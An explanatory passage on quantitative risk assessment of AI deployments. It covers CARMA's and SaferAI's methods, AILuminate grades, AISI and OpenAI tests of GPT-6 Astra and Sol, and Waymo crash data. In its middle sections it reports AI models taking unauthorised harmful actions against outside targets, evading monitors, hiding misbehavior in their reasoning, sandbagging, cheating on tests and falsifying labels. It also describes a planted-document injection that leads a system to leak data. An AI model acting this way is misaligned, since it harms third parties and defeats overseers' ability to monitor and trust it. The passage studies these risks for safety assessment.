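CARMA's assessors begin with four groups of "aspects": the system's capabilities, its domain knowledge, its affordances (the access and surroundings that let it act), and the parts of society it could affect. For a support agent, the capability might be writing database commands, the knowledge might be how the company stores its records, and the affordance would be write access. A taxonomy breaks each group down to individual hazards in successive levels, and assessors add hazards specific to their system.

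Assessors then take each aspect in turn, hold the others fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible if that aspect reaches its highest plausible level. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. For the support agent, assessors would ask what the present model could do with the widest write access anyone might give it. They also consider harm from incompetence, such as misreading a refund request, and from competence, such as efficiently carrying out a fraudster's plan. More thorough assessments also examine pairs of aspects, because a harmless skill can become dangerous when the system gains new access.

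For each serious hazard, assessors trace a pathway from the aspect to the harm. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can add outside documents to its reference library. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, the system stores it, and a later query retrieves it. The system then sends sensitive data to an outsider. Assessors can work forward from the document, as in an event tree, or backward from the leak, as in a fault tree. They can also apply "propagation operators", which describe how a harm spreads or grows. For example, many hospitals might adopt similar diagnostic models that all disadvantage the same group of patients.

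### Bands instead of exact probabilities

Assessors give each scenario a likelihood level and a severity level. Most likelihood levels cover a factor of ten. Level 8 runs from 1 in 10 to certainty, level 7 from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and so on. Each likelihood refers to a fixed period, such as one year. Wisakanto and colleagues chose ranges to avoid false precision about events that have never happened.

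Assessors calculate the likelihood of a scenario by multiplying the conditional probabilities of its steps. In a simple version, the AI has the capability, someone then misuses it, and harm follows. With hypothetical probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05 for these steps, the likelihood is 0.0045, which falls in level 6. If attackers bypass a safety filter 30% of the time in a test, assessors could use that result as partial evidence for one step, after judging how closely the test resembles real use.

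The final band can look more precise than its inputs justify. If assessors know each of three steps only to within a factor of ten, the product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range.

The severity bands are wider than the likelihood bands and grow towards the top of the scale.

| Severity level | Deaths | Width of band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 20 | 20-fold |
| 2 | 20 to 700 | 35-fold |
| 3 | 700 to 40,000 | 57-fold |
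| 4 | 40,000 to 3.5 million | 88-fold |
| 5 | 3.5 million to 500 million | 143-fold |
| 6 | over 500 million | no upper limit |

The limits come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, starting at 21, and rounding the result (21 × 34 = 714 becomes 700). The widening gaps between limits are meant to reflect how harm from AI might cascade through society. Equivalent scales cover financial and other kinds of damage. The financial scale starts at $10 million, so it excludes many failures that would worry a single company.

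A table then converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. The workbook puts the highest risk level for each group of aspects on a report card. A separate matrix counts the scenarios at each combination of likelihood and severity. A log records the assessors' evidence, assumptions and reasoning. When assessors on a team disagree, they compare their reasons and revise their estimates. The team then uses the highest remaining estimate.

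### What a grade can tell apart

The report card in Wisakanto and colleagues' framework can give the same grade to two deployments whose risks differ by a factor of 40, although they claim that the framework produces "comparable, quantified absolute risk estimates". Of the two support agents, deployment A causes 0.02 harmful events a year and deployment B causes 0.8. If each event costs $20 million, it falls in severity level 1. A has about a 2% chance of at least one event in a year, which is likelihood level 7, and B has about a 55% chance, which is level 8. The conversion table assigns risk level 4 to both.

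The matrix would still show that B has the higher likelihood level, but a smaller difference can disappear from the likelihood levels too. A deployment with a 6% chance of an event falls in the same band as A, although the event is three times as likely. If deployments are spread evenly over a logarithmic scale, two whose probabilities differ threefold will fall in the same tenfold band about 52% of the time. Halving a deployment's probability will leave it in the same band about 70% of the time, so a company that switched to a much safer model could easily see no improvement in the matrix. The bands can also exaggerate a difference. At severity level 1, a probability of 0.9% gives risk level 3 and 1.1% gives risk level 4.

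A single grade can cover very different levels of expected harm. Risk level 4 includes both a 1 in 100 chance of one death, an average of 0.01 deaths, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of nearly 3.5 million deaths, an average of almost 350. Anyone checking a deployment against a numerical limit would have to go back to the scenarios behind the grade.

The report card uses the highest grade among the scenarios, whereas an ordinary PRA adds up their risks. If a company gives its agent five new tools and each opens another level 4 scenario, the highest grade remains 4. This method also rewards a shallow search, because examining more scenarios can raise the grade but never lower it. The workbook records how deep each assessment went, and a fair comparison requires assessments of the same depth.

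Wisakanto and colleagues concede that the absolute risk levels will be imprecise and may not be perfectly reproducible. They value breadth more, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That is a reasonable argument for using the method to find serious risks, but a weak one for using its grades to rank similar deployments.

Assessors can also state how many versions of a model an assessment covers, from one build to a product series that includes future versions. Under the wider options, the first assessment serves as a baseline for models that don't exist yet. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend setting triggers for reassessment, such as major updates or newly discovered exploits, but a new version may be riskier before anyone notices that a trigger applies. If a second company reuses the assessment, the log of assumptions will probably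 be more useful than the grade, because the company can check each assumption against its own deployment.

According to CARMA's project page, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, the group released an alpha version of the workbook in November 2024 and the accompanying paper in April 2025. The paper describes the workbook as undergoing initial user tests and leaves larger case studies to future work.

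### Splitting a cyberattack into factors

SaferAI covers fewer scenarios in more detail. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out SaferAI's method, which builds on a companion review of risk management in other safety-critical industries. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

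Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. The methodology paper's lists of these give 560 combinations. The researchers discarded implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defense systems, and favored attacks with a historical record.

Expected annual damage is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The researchers split the probability of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics such as gaining initial access or running malicious code.

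The researchers first estimate every factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They base these estimates on historical rates, case studies and threat-intelligence reports, and an expert reviews each model. To test the review, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, and he objected to all three. This small test shows only that he could spot planted errors. He would have missed an honest mistake that he shared with the researchers.

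An invented example shows how the factors combine. The AI-assisted column assumes modest increases in each.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Probability of success | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.25 million | 1.25 |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $33.75 million | 3.4 |

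Expected damage with AI assistance is 3.4 times the baseline, although no single factor rises by more than half. The researchers call this ratio, a relative risk, "uplift". Experts estimate the AI-assisted values directly, so an error in the baseline cancels out of the ratio only if they scale their estimates from the baseline.

### Turning a test score into a probability

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for measuring what AI systems can do. The cyber models use Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and a second benchmark called BountyBench. Benchmark scores don't directly give the probability that a real attack will succeed, so experts have to estimate it from the scores. An earlier SaferAI paper, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), tried this with Cybench.

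The researchers rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each one, they ask experts to suppose that it is the hardest task an AI model can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times in ten. The experts then estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to complete a certain step of the attack. The researchers interpolate between these estimates to get a curve. If experts put the probability at 0.16 for the third task and 0.25 for the fourth, the estimate for a model halfway between them would be about 0.2.

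Experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They answer alone, discuss their answers as a group, and then revise them. Estimates for one attack can take experts up to a month of part-time work. To save effort, the researchers skip steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time without AI, since even if AI made success certain, the probability of each step would rise by less than 18% in relative terms.

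They also tried using language models in place of experts, having a model play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds and averaging its answers. The simulated experts were consistent across benchmarks. For AI systems with known scores on both, the uplift estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. But the simulated experts' estimates closely matched those of only one of two groups of human experts. Because one model plays all five roles, they also share its errors, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people.

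### Combining the steps by simulation

The researchers multiply the conditional probabilities of the steps when an attack needs every step to succeed, and calculate the probability that at least one route works when an attacker can try several. As an invented example, suppose a deceptive email works with probability 0.3 and exploiting a software flaw works with probability 0.2. The attacker succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44 if they can try both, or 0.25 if they have to commit to one and are equally likely to pick either.

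For each uncertain quantity, the researchers fit a distribution to an expert's answers. For unbounded quantities they use one whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

If an expert estimates between 2 and 20 attempts a year, with 5 most likely, the mean is (2 + 4 × 5 + 20) ÷ 6 = 7. A long upper tail raises the mean above the expert's best guess.

The simulation then repeats the calculation with random draws, as in other PRAs, but takes all the values for each run from one randomly chosen expert, because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the others too. Suppose each of the four ratios in the example has a 90% range from half to double its central value. If the errors are independent, the 90% range for the uplift is a factor of four either way, from 0.84 to 13.5, so AI might not increase the damage at all. If the errors are perfectly correlated,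 the range is a factor of sixteen either way, from 0.2 to 54.

Murray and colleagues simulate uncertainty about average annual damage, but not random variation from year to year. Their result can support a statement such as "we are 90% confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion". It can't by itself give the chance that damage in a particular year will exceed that amount, although the paper's abstract gives a claim of that kind as an example. They admit that the method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, enormous losses, and recommend modelling those separately.

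### What the nine models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI systems available at the time of the experiments than without AI. It was significantly higher still for a hypothetical AI that could reliably solve every task in the benchmarks. All four factors contributed to the increase. Among the fourteen tactics in the catalogue, the gains were largest for gaining initial access, running malicious code and causing the final damage. Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped skilled or unskilled attackers more.

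Nine human experts estimated the uplift for only one of these scenarios. The wider results rely heavily on simulated experts, and only one human expert checked their uplift values. On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts gave probabilities close to the humans' but often predicted much smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attacks. They also gave a lower total risk and narrower ranges, and the gap in total risk grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. The seven-out-of-nine result could therefore understate what human experts would have predicted, and its uncertainty ranges are probably too narrow.

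The human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, which can't exceed 1. Their disagreement also grew with the difficulty of the task, so it was greatest for the most capable AI systems. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

### Reusing the estimates for another model

SaferAI designed its curves for reuse. When a new model appears, an analyst can run the benchmark on it, read the new values off the curves and repeat the simulation without consulting the experts again. The next table shows what seems safe to keep.

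| Input | New model, same kind of attack | New type of attacker or target |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | Keep, if still recent | Estimate again |
| Curve from score to probability | Keep, if the benchmark still separates the models | Ask experts again |
| Attackers and attempts | Read off the curve | Ask experts again |
| Damage per success | Read off the curve | Estimate again |
| Safeguards and access to the model | Estimate for each deployment | Estimate for each deployment |

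The last row matters most for comparing deployments. The experts assume that attackers have full access to the AI, but a company may block harmful requests, verify its customers or limit their use of the system. Two deployments of the same model have the same benchmark score and so the same estimated uplift, even if one refuses nearly every request for help with an attack and the other refuses none. The analyst would have to add the effect of these safeguards, much as the calculation for the support agents includes the permission check and the reviewer.

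A curve also gives the same estimate to all models that solve every task, even if their capabilities differ. The experts made estimates only for the chosen tasks, so a small difference between two models' estimates depends on how the analyst interpolates between those tasks.

The choice of baseline can change the result even more. Suppose attackers in the invented example already have another AI system that raises expected damage to $27 million a year. A new model that raises it to $33.75 million has an uplift of 3.4 over no AI, but increases the damage by only 25% over the existing system. A company deciding whether to release the new model needs the second figure. To compare two new models, an analyst can divide one AI-assisted estimate by the other, since the no-AI baseline cancels out.

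### Objections and replies

SaferAI defends numerical risk estimates against the fair objection that multiplying guesses may only produce a precise-looking guess. It argues that numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree, and that events can prove the numbers wrong. Claims that use words such as "significant" are much harder to refute. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none follows, something in the model needs to change.

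This reply is only partly convincing because attacks and defences change while AI systems improve, which makes it hard to tell what caused a rise in damage. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the problem. As a fairer test, they hope to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out attacks. They also point to the prediction that, once AI systems solve all of BountyBench, attackers of one type would carry out noticeably more ransomware attacks that combine encryption with threats to publish stolen data. Security firms could check this prediction.

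Both methods can miss scenarios. SaferAI's selection favors attacks with a history, and Murray and colleagues accept that it could miss a new kind of attacker using a new method against a new target. They think such attacks make up a small part of the risk over the next twelve months, but that justification is weaker for estimates reused later. They also leave out the "leak" term that analysts normally include for unlisted routes to success, which is similar to Kaplan and Garrick's row for "other" scenarios. Omitted routes that AI doesn't affect would make the true uplift closer to 1 than estimated, while routes that AI opens for the first time would make it higher. CARMA's taxonomy covers a wider range of scenarios, but Murray and colleagues warn that it can produce an overwhelming number of them, and Wisakanto and colleagues agree that no method fully accounts for unknown risks.

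Attacks that are more likely to succeed also attract more attackers. SaferAI's experts consider whether AI will increase the number of attackers, but the simulation doesn't link that number to the probability of success. In the example, suppose the probability of success is 0.06 instead of 0.03, and the better odds double the number of attackers. Expected damage would then quadruple, but a simulation that treats the two factors separately would only double its estimate. Murray and colleagues left this link out to keep the calculation manageable.

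The AI itself might adapt by performing below its ability in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers may also fail to bring out everything a system can do. Either problem would lower the benchmark score and therefore every probability that analysts read off the curves. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other source of uncertainty if they included it in their models. If one AI model hides more of its ability than another, analysts comparing the two could also give the more dangerous one the lower estimate.

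When experts disagree, CARMA's teams keep the highest defensible estimate, while SaferAI keeps the full spread of estimates. Using the highest estimate is cautious for a single deployment but makes comparisons less reliable, because a larger team is more likely to include someone with an extreme view. Keeping the spread works better for comparisons if the same experts assess both models, because an analyst can then compare each expert's ratio of the two models' risks, as they would compare the ratios from two assessment teams.

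## Controlled tests that compare AI systems

SaferAI's experts had to estimate how much a model would help an attacker, but tests can directly measure some of the probabilities in a risk assessment, such as the probability that the support agents' model follows a harmful instruction. The result is a conditional probability, the chance of failure given a particular model version, written instructions, tools, inputs, time limit and definition of failure. The test doesn't measure how often those conditions arise in use, so the analysts need another source for that, such as the deployment's logs.

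Failure rates can be much higher in tests than in real use because testers often choose hard cases on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the error rates on one set of test conversations don't represent average traffic, because OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose a model fails in 10% of such conversations and only 1 in 500 real conversations is as hard. Hard conversations then cause one failure per 5,000 real conversations. An analyst who applied the 10% rate to all traffic would overestimate the failures from hard conversations by a factor of 500.

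### Grades relative to a reference system

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs AILuminate, a benchmark that grades chatbots. It sends each chatbot prompts designed to draw out harmful responses in twelve categories, such as violent crime, privacy and specialised advice. Automated evaluators count the responses that violate a written standard. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, every grade except the highest depends on how this count compares with a reference system's.

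| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of responses |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times as many as the reference system |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many |
| Poor | More than 3 times as many |

MLCommons builds the reference from the two publicly downloadable models with fewer than 15 billion parameters that score best on the benchmark. Version 1.0 came out in December 2024, and MLCommons still described that version on its website in June 2026.

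As with CARMA's risk levels, systems with the same grade can pose different levels of risk. For example, the risks of two chatbots rated Good can differ by a factor of three. An analyst also can't convert the grade into a probability without knowing the reference system's rate.

A chatbot's grade can change if MLCommons changes the reference it is compared with. Suppose a chatbot violates the standard in 0.8% of responses and the reference rate is 1%, which gives the chatbot a grade of Good. If MLCommons later built the reference from safer models with a rate of 0.5%, the same chatbot's rate would be 1.6 times the reference rate, and its grade would fall to Fair. MLCommons requires anyone who quotes a grade to name the language, the version, the system and the date they retrieved the result. These details let readers check whether two grades used the same reference.

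AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) lists other limits of version 1.0, including that it tests only exchanges of one prompt and one response. Version 1.0 is therefore a poor guide to a support agent that takes dozens of steps to finish a job.

### Astra and Sol

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a direct comparison of several OpenAI models. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) tested the models in simulated cybersecurity exercises. The instructions listed the systems that a model was allowed to attack. In the simulation, all the model's earlier attempts had failed, and someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated the response to every action, so no real system was at risk.

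GPT-6 Astra took an unrequested harmful action against an outside target in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra's rate was about 4.6 times Sol's.

The choice of scenarios can bias such a ratio. Souly and colleagues had an AI model write 100 scenarios. They set aside the ten in which Astra misbehaved most often in early testing and measured overall rates on the other 90. Comparing the models only on the ten would have been unfair to Astra. OpenAI's tests of resistance to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, have the opposite bias. The fixed set of prompts came from attacks on earlier models, so OpenAI expected those models to score worse.

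Chance matters too. Souly and colleagues ran each scenario five times, so 90 scenarios give 450 runs per model. If all the runs were independent, the 95% range for the ratio would be about 3.2 to 6.8. But five runs of the same scenario will tend to turn out alike. If they always did, each model would in effect have only 90 runs, and the range would be about 2 to 11. If half the variation lay between scenarios, 450 runs would be worth about 150, for a range of 2.4 to 9. (Both models faced the same scenarios, which should narrow these ranges somewhat.)

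HiBayES, a statistical framework that AISI released in 2025, estimates this from the data instead of assuming it. AISI designed it for hierarchical test results, such as runs within scenarios and scenarios within a larger set. A hierarchical model can also show whether a few scenarios produce most of the failures, which an overall percentage hides.

Some runs ended before the model could finish what it had started, so both percentages are lower bounds. Longer runs could raise or lower the ratio between them.

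### What the ratio means with safeguards on

AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which OpenAI designed to block this kind of activity. Souly and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have stopped much of it. The 29.2% is therefore the probability at only one fork of an event tree. The risk with safeguards on also depends on how often the safeguards miss an attempt.

The next table uses invented miss rates.

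| Safeguards miss | Sol: harm per run | Astra: harm per run | Astra ÷ Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of attempts by either model | 0.063% | 0.29% | 4.6 |
| 1% of Sol's, 5% of Astra's | 0.063% | 1.5% | 23 |
| 1% of Sol's, 0.2% of Astra's | 0.063% | 0.058% | 0.93 |

The ratio of 4.6 holds only if the safeguards work equally well on both models, and there are reasons to expect that they don't. OpenAI strengthened its protections for Astra and now monitors all external use of the model with tools, which could lower the miss rate. However, it found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehavior in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when told to, which could raise the miss rate.

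Based on the AISI result, safeguards would have to miss attempts 4.6 times less often to bring Astra's rate in these scenarios down to Sol's. The result doesn't show that a deployment of Astra with safeguards is 4.6 times as dangerous as one of Sol.

### Other tests rank the models the other way

Astra was safer than Sol in most of OpenAI's own tests. In one, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard cybersecurity tasks and planted nearby decoy targets that the models had no permission to attack. In another, it gave them office work in which careless actions could cause harm. It also replayed 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and had each model produce the next turn. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested whether the models would falsify labels in a simulated research task.

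| Test | Sol | Astra | Astra ÷ Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action against an outside target (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% | 4.6 |
| Attack on a decoy (OpenAI) | 55.4% | 0% | 0 |
| Unintended harmful outcome in office work (OpenAI) | 18.8% | 3.4% | 0.18 |
| Severe misbehavior in replayed coding tasks (OpenAI) | 0.135% | 0.063% | 0.47 |
| Falsified labels (Apollo Research) | 36% | 0.17% | 0.005 |

The ratio ranges from 4.6 to 0, so there is no single relative risk of Astra compared with Sol. AISI's exercises and OpenAI's decoy test gave different results even though both combine a very hard task with a forbidden target. This may be because Astra has learned to leave some kinds of forbidden target alone but not others. OpenAI did not train Astra on decoys like these, though its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that a rate of zero with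 two planted services is limited evidence about anything else.

Which model is riskier for a company depends on how often each situation arises. Suppose that a severe failure in coding and a harmful action in AISI's exercises do equal damage, and that no safeguards prevent either. Astra's failure rate is 0.072 percentage points lower than Sol's on ordinary coding tasks, but 22.9 points higher on tasks like AISI's. Astra is therefore the riskier choice if more than about 1 in 320 of the company's tasks are like AISI's. A customer-support agent may never be given such a task, while a security-testing agent could be given them daily.

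The replayed coding tasks are probably the best guide to ordinary use, because both models faced the same real requests. But the result is based on only 34 flagged tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol. An AI monitor flagged them partly by reading each model's written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe failures but only 45% of Astra's, the true counts would be about 81 and 76, and the apparent halving would almost disappear. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and OpenAI found signs of such recognition in 9.6% of Astra's replayed tasks and 2.8% of Sol's.

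### The same model in different surroundings

One sentence in the instructions can affect the rate of harmful actions more than the choice of model does. In the ten scenarios that Souly and colleagues had set aside, Astra took the harmful action in 26 of 50 runs (52%). After they added a line to the instructions stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49 runs (8%), a reduction by a factor of 6.4.

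The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. OpenAI's system card gives AISI's results from an earlier version of the exercises, in which a clearer statement of scope cut the count from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500, a factor of 30. AISI later made the simulation more realistic, and the later comparison used only the scenarios most likely to elicit the behavior from Astra. A company that used either factor for its own agent could easily be wrong by a factor of five.

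OpenAI's office tests are a better check of whether an instruction that helps one model also helps another. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of written instructions that tell the model when to stop and ask the user for approval.

| Model | Harmful outcomes without the policy | With the policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 0.42 |
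| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 0.43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 0.88 |

An analyst who had tested the policy only on Sol would have predicted 5.7% for Terra, which is correct, and 8.4% for Luna, which is slightly too high. Both models are in the same family as Sol. For Astra, which is from the next generation, the same relative risk gives a prediction of 1.4%, less than half the measured rate.

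The separate categories of harm suggest why. For Sol, the policy cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, but data leaks only from 14.1% to 8.8%. Astra seldom made unauthorised transactions even without the policy, and its rate of data leaks was about the same without the policy (4.3%) as with it (4.5%). Astra therefore already lacked much of the risk that the policy removes. As with the support agents and credential theft, the overall ratio depends on how much each type of failure contributes to the total.

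AISI has also studied such effects across many models. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied twelve features of the models' surroundings, such as whether the model had a stated goal, whether someone threatened to replace it, and how much irrelevant text it had to read. The researchers collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated settings and measured how often the models did things their users would not approve of, such as hiding a message.

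Their statistical model gives the odds of such an action as

odds = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

where b sets the baseline and each c is the effect of one feature. Each feature therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. When Järviniemi and colleagues pool their data, every combination of model and setting keeps its own baseline, but they all share the same effects. A company makes a similar assumption when it takes a ratio from deployment A and a baseline from deployment B. For example, if an instruction divides the odds by 4, a rate of 20% (odds of 0.25) falls to about 6%, and a rate of 4% falls to about 1%.

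The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goals and human goals, discouraging actions that humans would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult someone. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflicts, but models varied substantially. A company can therefore use the pooled effects to decide which parts of a new deployment to test first, but they are a poor substitute for testing it.

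Järviniemi and colleagues also describe a bias that can affect comparisons between deployments. Their first simulations produced almost no bad behavior, so they had to adjust the simulations until some appeared. If testers adjust a scenario until deployment A fails and then run it on deployment B, B will tend to look safer, partly because the testers chose a scenario in which A happened to do badly. To reduce this bias, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their adjustments on randomly chosen models and combinations of features.

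Analysts can also overlook the starting position of a test. AISI instructed three models to break into a simulated company network with strong defences, and reported the results in December 2026. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while Sol never succeeded. But an error in the network's settings gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The success rates therefore apply to an attacker who already has that access, and a PRA would need a separate estimate of how likely an attacker is to get it.

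Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network also had no human security team and that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. AISI thinks better agent software or a larger budget could have improved the models' results, so two companies that use the same model with different software and spending limits may have agents of different ability.

Small changes to the model itself can also matter. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model for a narrow task, by training it further on a limited set of examples, changed its behavior broadly. If the company fine-tuned deployment B's model on refund requests, it would have to repeat the test to find out whether the model still followed 2% of harmful instructions, even though refunds are unrelated to those instructions.

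### From a small test to a large deployment

Serious failures may be too rare to appear in a test. If a model fails on none of 1,000 test queries, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, which would mean 300 failures in 100,000 queries.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query by estimating the probability *p* that the model gives a harmful answer to it. A model's answers vary between attempts, so a query that it nearly always refuses may occasionally get a harmful answer. They estimate *p* by sampling many answers, or by calculating how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful answer. Then they examine how the largest values of *p* grow as the number of queries increases.

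Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the most dangerous queries, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it, so −ln *p* for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

In an invented example, the worst query in 100 typically has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. The values of −ln *p* are 6.91 and 4.61, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln *p* by two thirds. The last two rows of the table are forecasts.

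| Number of queries | −ln *p* for the worst query | *p* for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |

Many queries that are each unlikely to produce a harmful answer can also add up to a high risk. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

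Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using several Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of test size and deployment size they tried, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. About a third of the forecasts were too low and so understated the risk.

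Comparing two forecasts is harder than these figures suggest. Jones and colleagues used the method to predict which of two models would write the more effective attack for a fixed budget. Its predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. They were right 79% of the time when the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100. Such forecasts could reveal a very large difference in risk between two deployments, but probably not a halving.

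The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same mix as the queries in deployment. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the mix changes or when attackers adapt, and they checked forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the test. The company therefore can't just scale up deployment A's forecast to B's traffic. It would need a sample of B's own queries, though a few hundred might be enough for a rough forecast.

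### How scoring changes a comparison

Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure, and that decision can change the ratio between two models. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra had 0.47 times as many severe flags as Sol but 0.70 times as many minor ones. Astra had more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials, so a comparison of the risk of credential theft would favor Sol.

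Cheating makes scoring especially difficult. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI gave five models cybersecurity tests in which they had to find a hidden string of text while following set rules. All five sometimes used shortcuts or prohibited actions, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

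Suppose two models each find the string in 40% of runs. The first cheats in 14% of all runs and the second in 8%, and every cheating run succeeds. The models look equally capable if cheating runs count as successes, but the second looks better if they count as failures, because the success rates become 26% for the first and 32% for the second.

The effect can be much larger. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported that one model's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, a factor of about 25, depending only on how METR scored cheating. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

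How testers should score cheating depends on the harm that the PRA covers. If the concern is what a criminal could do with the model, a shortcut that would also work on a real target should count as a success. But taking the shortcut is itself the failure when the concern is that the model will break its operator's rules, whether or not the shortcut works. A company that reuses a test result from another deployment therefore has to check that the testers scored cheating in a way that fits the harm it wants to estimate.

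## Field records of self-driving cars

Records of real use can show how often each situation arises, which a controlled test leaves out, provided someone counts the amount of use as well as the failures. Operators of self-driving cars can do this more easily than most companies that deploy AI, because driving has a natural unit of use, the mile.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has the largest published record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, according to Waymo's published safety data. They had about 183 crashes that injured anyone, or 0.67 per million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77 per million miles in the same places. The relative risk is 0.67 ÷ 3.77 = 0.18, which Waymo reports as 82% fewer injury crashes.

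### Matching the human benchmark

The human figure of 3.77 is harder to establish than Waymo's 0.67. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, including very minor ones. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Human drivers rarely report such collisions to the police, so comparing all collisions would be unfair to Waymo. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause any injury, cause a serious injury or death, or set off an airbag.

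The ratio depends on the severity of the crashes counted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

Police records also miss many human crashes. NHTSA estimates that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the recorded human rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the human benchmark would be 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's estimated reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary by location, so a single national correction could be wrong for a given city. Waymo doesn't apply this correction when it compares airbag crashes, and it also finds an 82% reduction there.

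Waymo matches place and road type by using police records and mileage from the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, the same reweighting that Pearl and Bareinboim applied to age groups in New York. Waymo can't reweight by time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

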